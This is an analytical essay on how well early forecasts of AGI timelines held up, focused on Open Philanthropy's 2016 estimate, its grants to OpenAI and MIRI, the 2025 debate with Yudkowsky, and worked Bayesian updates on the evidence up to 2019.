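Two individuals had published early dates long before. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that engineers could best compare with a program. In a chapter posted online, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that it makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes

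1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina by 100,000, about the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. His estimate is about three times the figure Carey used for it in 2018.

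A graphics card that sold for about $1,600 in 2022 performs some 80 trillion operations per second, close to the 10^14 that Moravec estimated it takes to run a brain. But his estimate didn't cover training. At 10^14 operations per second, training GPT-3 would take 100 years. Companies trained the language models of the 2020s on thousands of chips running together.

In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson and Hans Moravec discussed whether AI progress depends on how powerful a computer the typical researcher has (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If it does, Hanson asked, why not speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest? DeepMind and OpenAI later tried giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

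In a 2011 interview on the discussion site LessWrong, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, put a 50 percent chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. TIME reports that Legg had first made the prediction about a decade earlier, and that many people found such talk "completely bonkers". His estimate has changed little since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now sees an even chance by 2028 of a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, with full AGI three to six years later.

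At the end of 2011, Legg also made a shorter-term prediction that is easier to check. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all of it learned. No such system existed at the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, appeared in May 2022. Missing by two or three years over a decade is very good forecasting, but in January 2020, the month the scaling laws were published, a funder who used the proto-AGI as a test would have trusted Legg's forecasts less.

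### The skeptics

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's deep learning team and was then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody could work productively on a problem so far off. People now quote the comparison as a blunder, but the argument is a serious one for a funder, because money does no good if there is no useful work to fund.

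In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Legg and Christiano, published a method for training AI from human judgments of its behavior, which later became a standard way to make chatbots helpful. So there was useful work to do within about two years of Ng's remark, though it is harder to say how much of it a donor could have funded in 2015.

Ng thought scale mattered, but he had doubts about how far it would take AI. He liked to compare AI to a rocket that needs a huge engine and a lot of fuel, meaning large networks and plenty of data. In the *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016, he offered a rule of thumb that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. The rule was an excellent guide to the products of 2016, but it was not much use as a limit six years later, when language models were writing essays and working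 programs.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the most thorough case against relying on deep learning alone in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, posted in January 2018. He listed ten weaknesses, including that deep learning needed far more data than people do, transferred poorly to new situations, could not reliably infer what a text left unstated, and gave answers that nobody could fully trust. He did not want to abandon deep learning, but he thought it would need other techniques to reach general intelligence, and he asked whether its progress was close to stalling.

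These were fair descriptions of the systems of early 2018, but some have held up better than others. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, which few people expected, but only after training on 300 billion tokens, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime. So Marcus was right that training requires a lot of data, and wrong if he thought this would prevent quick learning afterward. He also proposed a harder test, in which a program would watch any video or read any text and answer open-ended questions about the characters' motives. Current models do this routinely. His criticism about trust still applies, because they also still present false statements with confidence.

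Both sides claim to have been right about whether deep learning would need other techniques. Today's leading systems add reinforcement learning, web search and the ability to run code to a large language model. Marcus counts running code as the kind of hybrid he asked for, while believers in scale reply that most of the systems' ability comes from the language model. On either view, deep learning's limits were not where a reader of the paper in 2018 would have expected them.

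A funder could not have refuted Marcus in 2018. The best reply was that several of the ten weaknesses he listed might shrink as networks grew. The evidence for this was a handful of learning curves from Baidu and Google, which measured average error, not whether networks could draw inferences or be trusted.

### What insiders believed

Amodei worked under Ng at Baidu from late 2014. In interviews since 2023, he has recalled noticing that a speech recognizer he was trying to improve there got better whenever he made the network bigger, gave it more data or trained it for longer. Sutskever later told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei says he set out the general idea in an internal document from about 2017, *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis*, and that GPT-1 convinced him language was the place to apply it.

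Successful people tend to remember having had a plan, so Dario Amodei's later account of his expectations may be biased. Baidu's 2016 speech paper and OpenAI's 2018 compute analysis, both of which he helped write, offer some support for it from the time. But Andrew Ng had the same speech results and did not draw the same conclusion about general AI, so the data alone was evidently not enough to lead to it.

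More direct evidence comes from the emails of OpenAI's founders, many of which became public in 2024 through court filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and through the company's replies. Musk had co-founded the laboratory and was its largest early donor. In mid-2017 Sutskever argued to him that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only lacked modern hardware, so faster hardware would determine which breakthroughs were possible. That September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to Musk's terms for a for-profit company because they might leave one man in control of AGI. Their dispute over control suggests that they expected AGI sooner than 2061.

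Musk had read these arguments, but in December 2018 he still wrote that OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant beside DeepMind without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI announced GPT-2 seven weeks later. The Microsoft deal soon showed that Musk was right about the money, but he did not see that the most important work was already under way, even though he had better access than any foundation.

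An outsider could have learned about the general belief in scale by asking. Brockman and Sutskever gave talks, Legg liked to raise the subject to see how people reacted, and Amodei advised Open Philanthropy. There were also meetings about when AGI might arrive. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann 2017) reports on a workshop that the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, held on this question in San Francisco in August 2017. The people listed include Miles Brundage and Tom Brown of Google Brain, who was later the first author of the GPT-3 paper.

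A grantmaker who spent a month on such conversations in 2017 would probably have come away with dates for AGI between 2022 and the 2040s, a few decades earlier than those in the published surveys. The main reason they would have heard was that bigger networks kept working better. Hardly anyone in 2017 thought language models deserved special attention, so the grantmaker would not have learned to watch them. They would also have had to allow for selection bias, because people who think AGI is far away rarely take jobs at institutes that study it or travel to San Francisco to discuss when it will arrive.

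### The forecasts people remember

Gwern writes that everyone who truly believed in deep learning in 2010 could have fit in a moderate-sized conference room, and names Hans Moravec, Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Jürgen Schmidhuber among the few who foresaw the decade's progress. Gwern made this list in 2020, when it was already clear who had been right.

Many other confident people had been wrong. *Timeline of AI timelines* records Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and I. J. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. It also lists a 1988 prediction by Moravec, with the date 2010. Moravec's estimates changed considerably, though the one people quote is his 1998 hardware forecast. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that in the 1970s he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second, a hundredth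 of his later figure. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

Legg's prediction similarly appeared in a series of interviews, for which LessWrong also lists the statistician Larry Wasserman, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the computer scientist Michael Littman and several others. A reader in 2011 had no special reason to pick out Legg, except perhaps that he had just started a company to build what he was predicting, which could equally have been a reason to trust his prediction less.

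Chance alone will produce a few prophets. Suppose 30 people each draw a year between 2001 and 2100 from a hat. Each has about a 5 percent chance of landing within two years of the right answer, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79 percent.

Legg and Moravec did much better than guess at random, since both gave reasons and both expected computing power to matter as much as it did. But the calculation shows why a single accurate date is weak evidence that a funder should have listened to the person who predicted it. A longer record is better evidence, though few of the people now famous for foresight have left one comparable to Brundage's. He published a list of short-term AI predictions with a probability for each, and then scored them. He had given a 70 percent chance to a superhuman program for the video game Montezuma's Revenge and a 60 percent chance to essentially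 solving speech recognition, and he marked both predictions as false.

Selection also works against the skeptics, because people quote their worst sentences without the arguments around them. The forecasters people single out as right will also keep changing. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that every group of forecasters it reviews has shortened its estimates in recent years, so for now anyone who gave an early date looks wise. If AGI has not arrived by 2045, people will look back and credit different forecasters.

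Forecasts are safer to rely on when somebody collected them as a set and reported them in full. Grace and colleagues did this for 352 researchers, and Ord did it for seven colleagues and himself. The middle date was 2061 in the larger group and 2034 in the smaller one. The larger group knew less about the question, but the smaller group had chosen to work on it, so a funder in 2017 would have had reason to give some weight to both.

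## What did the largest longtermist funder believe and do?

In May 2016, while Grace and colleagues were surveying machine learning researchers, Karnofsky published two long Open Philanthropy posts about advanced AI. He wrote them before anyone knew how deep learning would turn out, so they are better evidence of what the funder believed than its staff's or critics' later recollections.

### The position in 2015

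The people who built Open Philanthropy had followed the subject for years by then. In 2011, while still at GiveWell, they began talking with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt met with MIRI in 2013 to discuss its strategy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of a brief investigation from about 2015. So Amodei was discussing AI with Karnofsky before he joined Baidu, where he watched speech recognition improve with scale.

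In that write-up, the staff said it was plausible that machines would do many or all human mental tasks some time this century. They gave no probability, and thought the date was difficult or impossible to forecast with confidence. They also described how small the field was. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had just given the nonprofit Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers.

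### The 10 percent estimate

A year later Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more and called this view moderately robust. He was highly confident that the estimate would still be at least 1 percent after even the most thorough investigation.

His definition of transformative AI was broad and didn't require a system to match people at everything. AI would count if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology as important as those of the industrial revolution. It would also count if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs, or jobs earning more than half of all wages, at about the cost of a human worker. AI surveillance or weapons that changed the world as much would count too.

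Karnofsky put little weight on surveys. He thought the most useful was Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI authors, but he believed the respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts that could be investigated. He thought their forecasts could be too early, because people who answer such surveys may be enthusiasts, or too late, because they may have projected past progress forward without allowing for rising investment in the field, including the several large laboratories that companies had founded or bought since 2010. He also thought affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power, but that this had very limited relevance to what AI could do.

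Karnofsky relied mainly on his technical advisers. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had spent several months on a list of "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do and researchers had not yet reproduced. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting with them and three other early-career researchers, and the six continued to refine the list. Karnofsky concluded from these discussions that the list was not clearly long, that many of the problems might share a solution or yield to further work on deep learning, and that none clearly needed decades of trial and error. He thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. He also gathered that the advisers' own guesses, taken together, came to 10 percent or more.

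To show that he did not give every exciting technology the same odds, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5 percent chance or less of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. He could name several hard steps in that project, some of which involved slow experiments and regulators. He could find no comparable obstacles for AI.

The weak point is that Karnofsky did not publish the list, so nobody outside could judge whether the problems were well chosen. He acknowledged this and did not expect the post to convince readers who lacked advisers of their own. He did look for disagreement. In the second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he reports that Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with researchers it did not know well, especially skeptics, and had held 25. It met fewer strong skeptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers who might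 have been skeptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the risks. He also worried that his friends and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber".

Karnofsky said his estimate would have fallen below 10 percent if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had guessed lower. He also said he would have thought quite differently if surveys had given much later dates, or if hardware trends had left computers decades short of the brain. He did not say what would have raised the estimate, which later became the more important question.

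Open Philanthropy's 10 percent estimate was not bold, since the most-cited authors had given the same chance to a more demanding kind of AI by 2024, twelve years before the funder's date. Open Philanthropy stood out in 2016 because it reorganized its work around such a chance, while most people with similar views did nothing about them. Karnofsky saw a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the overconfident AI forecasts of the early decades, and he accepted that the forecasts of 2016 could also look "misguided in retrospect". Accepting that risk fitted the funder's policy of "hits-based giving", which means backing risky projects in the hope that a few great successes will make up for many failures.

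### How the reasoning held up

Karnofsky's central guess, that a few general methods might bring progress on many fronts at once, has held up well. A transformer trained to predict text, then adjusted through human feedback and reinforcement learning, now writes essays, programs and proofs. The part of his forecast about the number of breakthroughs is hard to grade, because this could count as one, three or ten.

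His warning about unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabeled data, is easier to check. AlexNet and its successors learned from photographs that people had labeled by hand, and no one could label enough data to teach a machine everything. Karnofsky gave unsupervised learning as an example of a problem that might prove very difficult and lead to "a dramatic slowdown in progress in the near future".

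In language, by contrast, predicting the next token needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answer. GPT-1 and BERT both learned mainly from unlabeled text in 2018, and the title of OpenAI's GPT-2 paper included the word "unsupervised." So within three years of his 2016 post, the one obstacle Karnofsky had named was being overcome. An analyst who reread the post beside the GPT-2 paper in February 2019 could have noticed this without knowing about GPT-3. It would have been a reason to raise the estimate, though how strong a reason is debatable, since GPT-2 did most practical tasks badly and had learned only from text.

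Karnofsky's post contains almost nothing about scale. He mentions hardware as a threshold that computers might already have crossed and as one reason deep learning had become practical. He doesn't discuss the possibility that the same networks would keep improving as they grew, although Amodei says he had seen this at Baidu by then. Perhaps Amodei was not yet sure of it, or had not convinced Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy had reached a sensible number by counting missing ideas, which gave it no particular reason to watch learning curves or compute.

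### Did the estimate move before 2020?

AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's compute analysis and GPT-2 all came out between October 2017 and February 2019. The clearest account of whether they changed the published estimate is Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. In it, he calls a November 2021 post the best public description of his views at that time, and broadly for several years before. The post puts the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, the same as in 2016. It puts the chance at 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

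So the floor stayed where it was for five and a half years, although this shows less than it seems to. "At least 10 percent" covers 12 percent and 35 percent equally well. Karnofsky could have become much more worried after GPT-2 without having to change a word, and in 2021 he said he could sympathize with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40 to 50 percent. Keeping the same end date also implies a small increase. If the chance is the same every year and comes to 10 percent over 20 years, then after five years in which nothing happens the chance for the remaining 15 is

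1 − 0.9^(15/20) ≈ 7.6 percent.

Someone who still said 10 percent in 2021 had therefore become only slightly more confident in an early arrival, even though the period included GPT-3.

The other record from just after the period is the draft report that Cotra published in September 2020. She estimated in six ways how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, and asked when somebody would be able to afford it. According to passages quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, her central estimates for 2020 ran from 10^28 operations, based on what a human brain does in a lifetime, to 10^41, based on the whole of evolution. The lowest is about 30,000 times what GPT-3 used. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve these requirements every two to three and a half years. Weighing the six methods, she arrived at a median of 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

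In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021), one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. His median date for transformative AI was 2060, ten years later than hers. By December 2025 he put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50 percent. In four years, his median had moved earlier by almost 30 years, and he accepts that his earlier view may count as "bad AI timelines", depending on how foreseeable the change was.

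### Where the money went

The first commitment in 2016 was mostly staff time. Karnofsky called AI a larger "bet" for that year than any other cause, but he meant the hours of senior staff, which were scarcer than money. He knew of few "shovel-ready" grants that the staff could investigate and recommend quickly, and warned that they might not recommend large amounts for a long time. He planned a formal review after about a year. He would have kept AI as a focus, but at a lower priority, even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible.

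Money followed sooner than he had suggested it might. The table lists some of the main grants of the period.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for the research grants that Musk also funded | $1.2 million |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
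| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million over five years |

Spread evenly over their terms, these grants come to about $12 million for 2018 and $23 million for 2019. Open Philanthropy made other AI grants too, so its true totals were higher. In early 2017 it gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics, $16 million over three years, or a little over $5 million a year. By this rough measure, its AI funding was at least comparable to its funding for other catastrophic risks well before GPT-3. The sums were also large relative to the field in 2015, when two of its main institutes ran on $1 million a year each.

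More than half of the $96 million in the table went to a think tank that studies technology and national security. This fits Karnofsky's 2016 posts, in which he wanted more institutions to work on policy and strategy. But he was wary of publicity. He thought regulating AI at the time would probably do no good and might do harm, and he feared people paid to think about its misuse would have an incentive to stir up alarm. Someone who now wishes governments had acted on AI earlier could reasonably object to that caution, even if they accept everything the funder believed about AI timelines.

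### The OpenAI grant

The OpenAI grant is hard to fault if judged only on speed. Open Philanthropy made it ten months after the 2016 posts, three months before Google researchers introduced the transformer and more than a year before GPT-1. It was a large commitment to a laboratory that few people outside the field had heard of and that later set off the current AI boom.

However, OpenAI was an odd choice by one of Open Philanthropy's own criteria. The funder prefers causes that other donors neglect, and Karnofsky had noted in 2016 that OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was equal to 3 percent of that. But the backers did not pay most of what they had pledged. OpenAI has since said that it received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of the donations. One year's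 installment of its grant was about twice the estimated cost of training GPT-3.

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, with a role in overseeing its work on safety and governance. The funder also disclosed that Amodei, who by then worked at OpenAI, was Open Philanthropy's technical adviser and the brother of Karnofsky's fiancée. People in the "echo chamber" that Karnofsky had worried about a year earlier were thus directly involved in one of the funder's largest grants.

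The grant's effects are hard to assess. In June 2017 a team that included Amodei and Christiano published the method of training AI from human judgments, but they must have done most of that work before the grant could have helped. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which made the grant unimportant to its budget. Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to reinstate him within days, which is a reason to doubt that the board seat was valuable. The claim that the grant did harm depends on showing that OpenAI would have grown more slowly without it, which is doubtful once Microsoft had invested.

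If Open Philanthropy had doubted in 2017 that neural networks would amount to much, it would have had no reason to seek a seat on OpenAI's board. Critics would now have one fewer grant to object to, but they could fault the funder for being late. The grant to OpenAI doesn't reveal much about the funder's timelines. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* points out that it would make sense with long timelines, with short ones, or for unrelated reasons, such as Altman's talent for persuading people to give him money.

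### The charge that long timelines controlled the money

Yudkowsky posted his criticism on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025 and asked people with inside knowledge to contradict it. As evidence, he cited Cotra's report and another by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, which put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. He also relied on his memory of the funder's staff telling him in person that these two reports represented its view, and that views like them would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did.

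Karnofsky's own figures support that last memory, since his median was 2060 and hers was 2050. The commenter with inside knowledge, probably the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, accepts both the 30-year median and the claim that the funder put the risk of ruin at about 10 percent around 2020. Shah had worked at the Berkeley center that Open Philanthropy funded. So Yudkowsky was broadly right about what Open Philanthropy believed.

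Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that Open Philanthropy has supported, argues in the LessWrong discussion that those beliefs did not direct the grants. He says that many of the staff thought a funder could do more good in scenarios where AI comes soon and is hard to control, and that most of the AI safety money was aimed at those scenarios. A funder can act this way without expecting such a scenario. If a dollar does ten times as much good when AI arrives within 20 years, a funder that sees a 10 percent chance of that should give it slightly more than half of the weight in its plans, because 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1.

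Shlegeris's best evidence is the 2016 passage in which Karnofsky says that AI would have had a lower priority without the 10 percent chance. It is strong because it dates from the time and directly describes how a belief affected a decision. It shows that the possibility of early AI affected at least how the staff spent their time. Shlegeris bases his claims about the later grants on his own impressions, and he admits that he backed up only some of what he said.

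Karnofsky adds that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He has an obvious interest in being believed, and outsiders cannot see the planning documents that would confirm his account. The public grants cannot confirm or refute it, because he had decided in 2016 to favor work that would be useful in many scenarios. A five-year grant to train graduate students at Berkeley makes sense if AI arrives in 2050, but it would also have been useful by 2030. A seat on a laboratory's board makes most sense if that laboratory might succeed fairly soon.

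The replies did not clearly meet Yudkowsky's stricter test, which was whether anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of ruin had controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Shlegeris says that many staff members held such views but does not name one who had that power. Karnofsky, who was in charge, had a median timeline of 2060, though he is a better counterexample on the risk of ruin. In 2016 he had the rough impression that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, but commenters found that in August 2022 he published a range of odds for an AI takeover with a very high upper end. He now says he would lower that upper end, perhaps to around 50 percent.

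When Shlegeris pressed him on short timelines, Yudkowsky mostly shifted from what Open Philanthropy had aimed at to what it had achieved. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10 percent chance of sinking within the week while somebody else is trying to fill the lifeboats. He thought that a funder who believes disaster is distant and pays for research just in case tends to get papers that do more harm than good. This may be true of some grants, but he gave no examples. The analogy also only works if the passengers would otherwise have gone to the lifeboats, and in 2016 few people outside MIRI and a handful of similar groups were looking for ways to avoid an AI disaster.

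### MIRI and the question of deference

Part of the dispute concerns MIRI itself, where Yudkowsky has a personal stake. One commenter in the LessWrong thread says that, by Open Philanthropy's own account of the 2016 grant, it considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same commenter repeated a rumor that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when the funder's staff consulted them. If both are right, Open Philanthropy held back partly to protect its standing with mainstream researchers, which has little to do with when AI will arrive. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy raised its support from $0.5 million for one year to $1.25 million a year, so it had not shut MIRI out.

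Yudkowsky also suspects that people who depend on a funder come to say what it wants to hear. A speaker who may be Shah recalls that, while at the Berkeley center, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about some question. To his frustration, they refused to answer because they did not want the people they funded to adopt their opinions. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that at least one staff member took the danger Yudkowsky describes seriously.

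Yudkowsky took the pessimism of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about AI as a sign that they had sensed what a cautious funder wanted to hear. Another participant in the discussion compared their forecasts with Cotra's. Cotra had projected in 2020 that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, they would have guessed far higher. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that he should think somewhat worse of superforecasters as judges of AI.

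The same numbers also support the defense. Cotra's spending forecasts, a subject close to her method, were far more accurate than those professional forecasters made two years later with more evidence. A forecaster could be right about compute and still expect the resulting capabilities much too late.

### Early compared with whom?

Several replies defended the funder by comparing it with everyone else. Shah calls its conduct between 2016 and 2020 one of its greatest strengths. He argues that the great majority of people then believed general AI was a long way off, and that Open Philanthropy took a few weak arguments seriously enough to put a lot of effort into the chance that they were right. The size of the field in 2015 supports his argument.

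Open Philanthropy was early by the standards of philanthropy, but rather late compared with the people close to it. In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, MacAskill says that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. The Oxford group that Ord questioned in 2017 gave a median forecast of 2034. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, defends Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as honest attempts to work things out in public, which gave others something specific to argue with. Yudkowsky accepts that they were honest, but thinks that sincere people can still be led toward conclusions that suit their funders and friends.

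Matthew Barnett, another commenter there, points out that Cotra used a very demanding definition of transformative AI. She meant software able to raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, to between 20 and 30 percent a year. Barnett's own median estimate for its arrival is 2045, so he doesn't think events have refuted her date. People who say Cotra was wrong often have in mind something that would come earlier, such as an AI that can do most office work.

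Yudkowsky's record is hard to compare with Cotra's because he avoided giving dates. One LessWrong user infers a median of about 2028 to 2030 from a bet and a remark. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and in December 2022 he commented on whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. On that reading, he will look better than Cotra if AI that could replace humanity arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. Yudkowsky rejects the exercise. He says he told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that he called her timelines too long only because she would have expected him to say which direction she was wrong in.

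That position may be more honest, but it would have been little use to someone setting a budget. Karnofsky says he knows of very few people who contradicted him with equally specific statements that now look more correct. He credits one, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and led the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each number he thought was wrong, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky sees this as proof that the method could produce any date its user liked. Kokotajlo says that working with the model changed his mind.

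## How far should the evidence have moved a reasonable funder?

Cotra and Kokotajlo got median dates about 20 years apart from the same spreadsheet because they put different numbers into it. Any model of what a funder should have believed also depends on its inputs, but a very small model makes it easy to see which inputs matter. The one used here starts with Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and updates it on the public evidence up to the end of 2019. Nobody has measured how strong that evidence was, so the strengths used here are illustrative guesses.

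### From evidence to belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability. It is simplest with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1/9. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a system like GPT-2 had a 60 percent chance of appearing by 2019 if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and a 30 percent chance if it does not. The ratio is then 2.

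Now give a ratio of 1.5 to each of three other signals: the game-playing programs, the growth of training compute and the learning curves. If the four signals are independent, their ratios multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 6.75. The new odds are

1/9 × 6.75 = 0.75,

which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43 percent. A funder who believed that at the end of 2019 would have had good reason to reorganize most of its work.

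But the signals were not independent. AlphaGo Zero was the largest system in OpenAI's compute trend, so using both partly counts one event twice. GPT-2's scores at four sizes formed a short learning curve. All four signals reflected the same development, a few rich laboratories training larger networks, and someone who already knew about it would have learned less from each new signal. The right likelihood ratio for each signal is therefore conditional on the earlier ones. If the first ratio is 1.5 and the next three are only 1.15, 1.1 and 1.05, the joint ratio is about 2. The new odds are 2/9, a probability of 18 percent.

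The compute signal could even count against early AI, as Garfinkel argued. Someone convinced by that argument might use a ratio of 2/3 instead of 1.5. The table shows the effect of this change and of different starting points.

| How the signals combine | Joint ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four independent | 6.75 | 26% | 43% | 63% |
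| Independent, compute trend ignored | 4.5 | 19% | 33% | 53% |
| Independent, compute trend counts against early AI | 3 | 14% | 25% | 43% |
| All four overlap heavily | 2 | 10% | 18% | 33% |

The starting point matters about as much as the overlap, and Karnofsky had said only "at least" 10 percent. Two people could agree on everything that happened between 2016 and 2019 and still end up with estimates of 10 and 63 percent.

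Even the ratio of 2 for GPT-2 may be too high. If transformative AI does not arrive by 2036, it may still arrive in 2045, and then something like GPT-2 could easily have appeared by 2019 too. Karnofsky's 2021 figures were 10 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by 2060, so 40 of the 90 points against 2036 were for the 24 years after it. Suppose GPT-2 had a 60 percent chance of appearing on time if transformative AI arrives by 2060, and a 30 percent chance if it comes later or never. Its average chance without transformative AI by 2036 is

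(40 × 60% + 50 × 30%) / 90 ≈ 43%,

and the ratio falls to 60/43, or 1.4. Strong evidence that AI will transform the world this century can be rather weak evidence that it will do so within 17 years.

Commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* also disagree about how far a rough argument should move anyone. Shah says that someone who starts with very vague opinions can reasonably move a long way on even an error-prone argument, provided it has some connection to reality. Another commenter answers that people will produce crazy arguments for any given date whether or not it is right, so one more should hardly change the odds. Shah agrees about arguments that are crazy in that sense, but doubts that Cotra's was one of them. Shah's first point would justify a large shift here only if the 10 percent was little more than a guess, but Karnofsky had called it moderately robust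 after months of work by his advisers.

The public evidence seems to justify a joint likelihood ratio between 2 and 3 at most, which raises a 10 percent prior to between 18 and 25 percent. Private evidence could justify a larger update. A funder who had heard the Oxford group's median of 2034, and thought that group well informed, might have ended up closer to 40 percent.

### Evidence that a funder could see coming

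A funder also has to allow for evidence that has not arrived yet. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that people who expect to be more worried once they meet more advanced systems should be more worried now. This follows from the rule that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

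People sometimes take the rule to mean that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind, but Carlsmith shows that this is wrong. In his example, someone gives an 80 percent chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it is not. Their overall estimate should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

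A funder can expect an 80 percent chance that their estimate will rise by 8 points and a 20 percent chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

The rule also limits how likely an estimate is to rise by a large factor. The chance that it will later double is at most 50 percent, and the chance that it will rise tenfold is at most 10 percent. If a funder whose estimate was 10 percent thought there was a 60 percent chance that it would later reach 20 percent, the average of its possible future estimates would be at least 12 percent, so its current estimate should already have been at least 12 percent.

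Open Philanthropy could have used this in 2016. Karnofsky had named learning from unlabeled data as a problem that might hold the field back. Suppose he had thought there was a 40 percent chance that researchers would largely overcome it in language within three years, and that this would raise his estimate to 25 percent. Suppose he would otherwise have dropped to 8 percent. The average is

0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 8% ≈ 15%,

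and he should have said 15 percent from the start. Nobody can tell whether he made this mistake, because he did not publish what would have raised his estimate.

Carlsmith admits to a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance of building the relevant kind of system by then at 65 percent. Together these figures implied that if he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92 percent sure that things would be fine. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk. He had followed the field closely and had no particular reason to expect progress to slow, yet the models of 2023 still surprised what he calls his "gut". His mistake was about danger rather than dates, and he made it after GPT-3. But he worked at Open Philanthropy,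 and his account is good evidence that a well-informed person there could accept the trend intellectually without an intuitive sense of its consequences.

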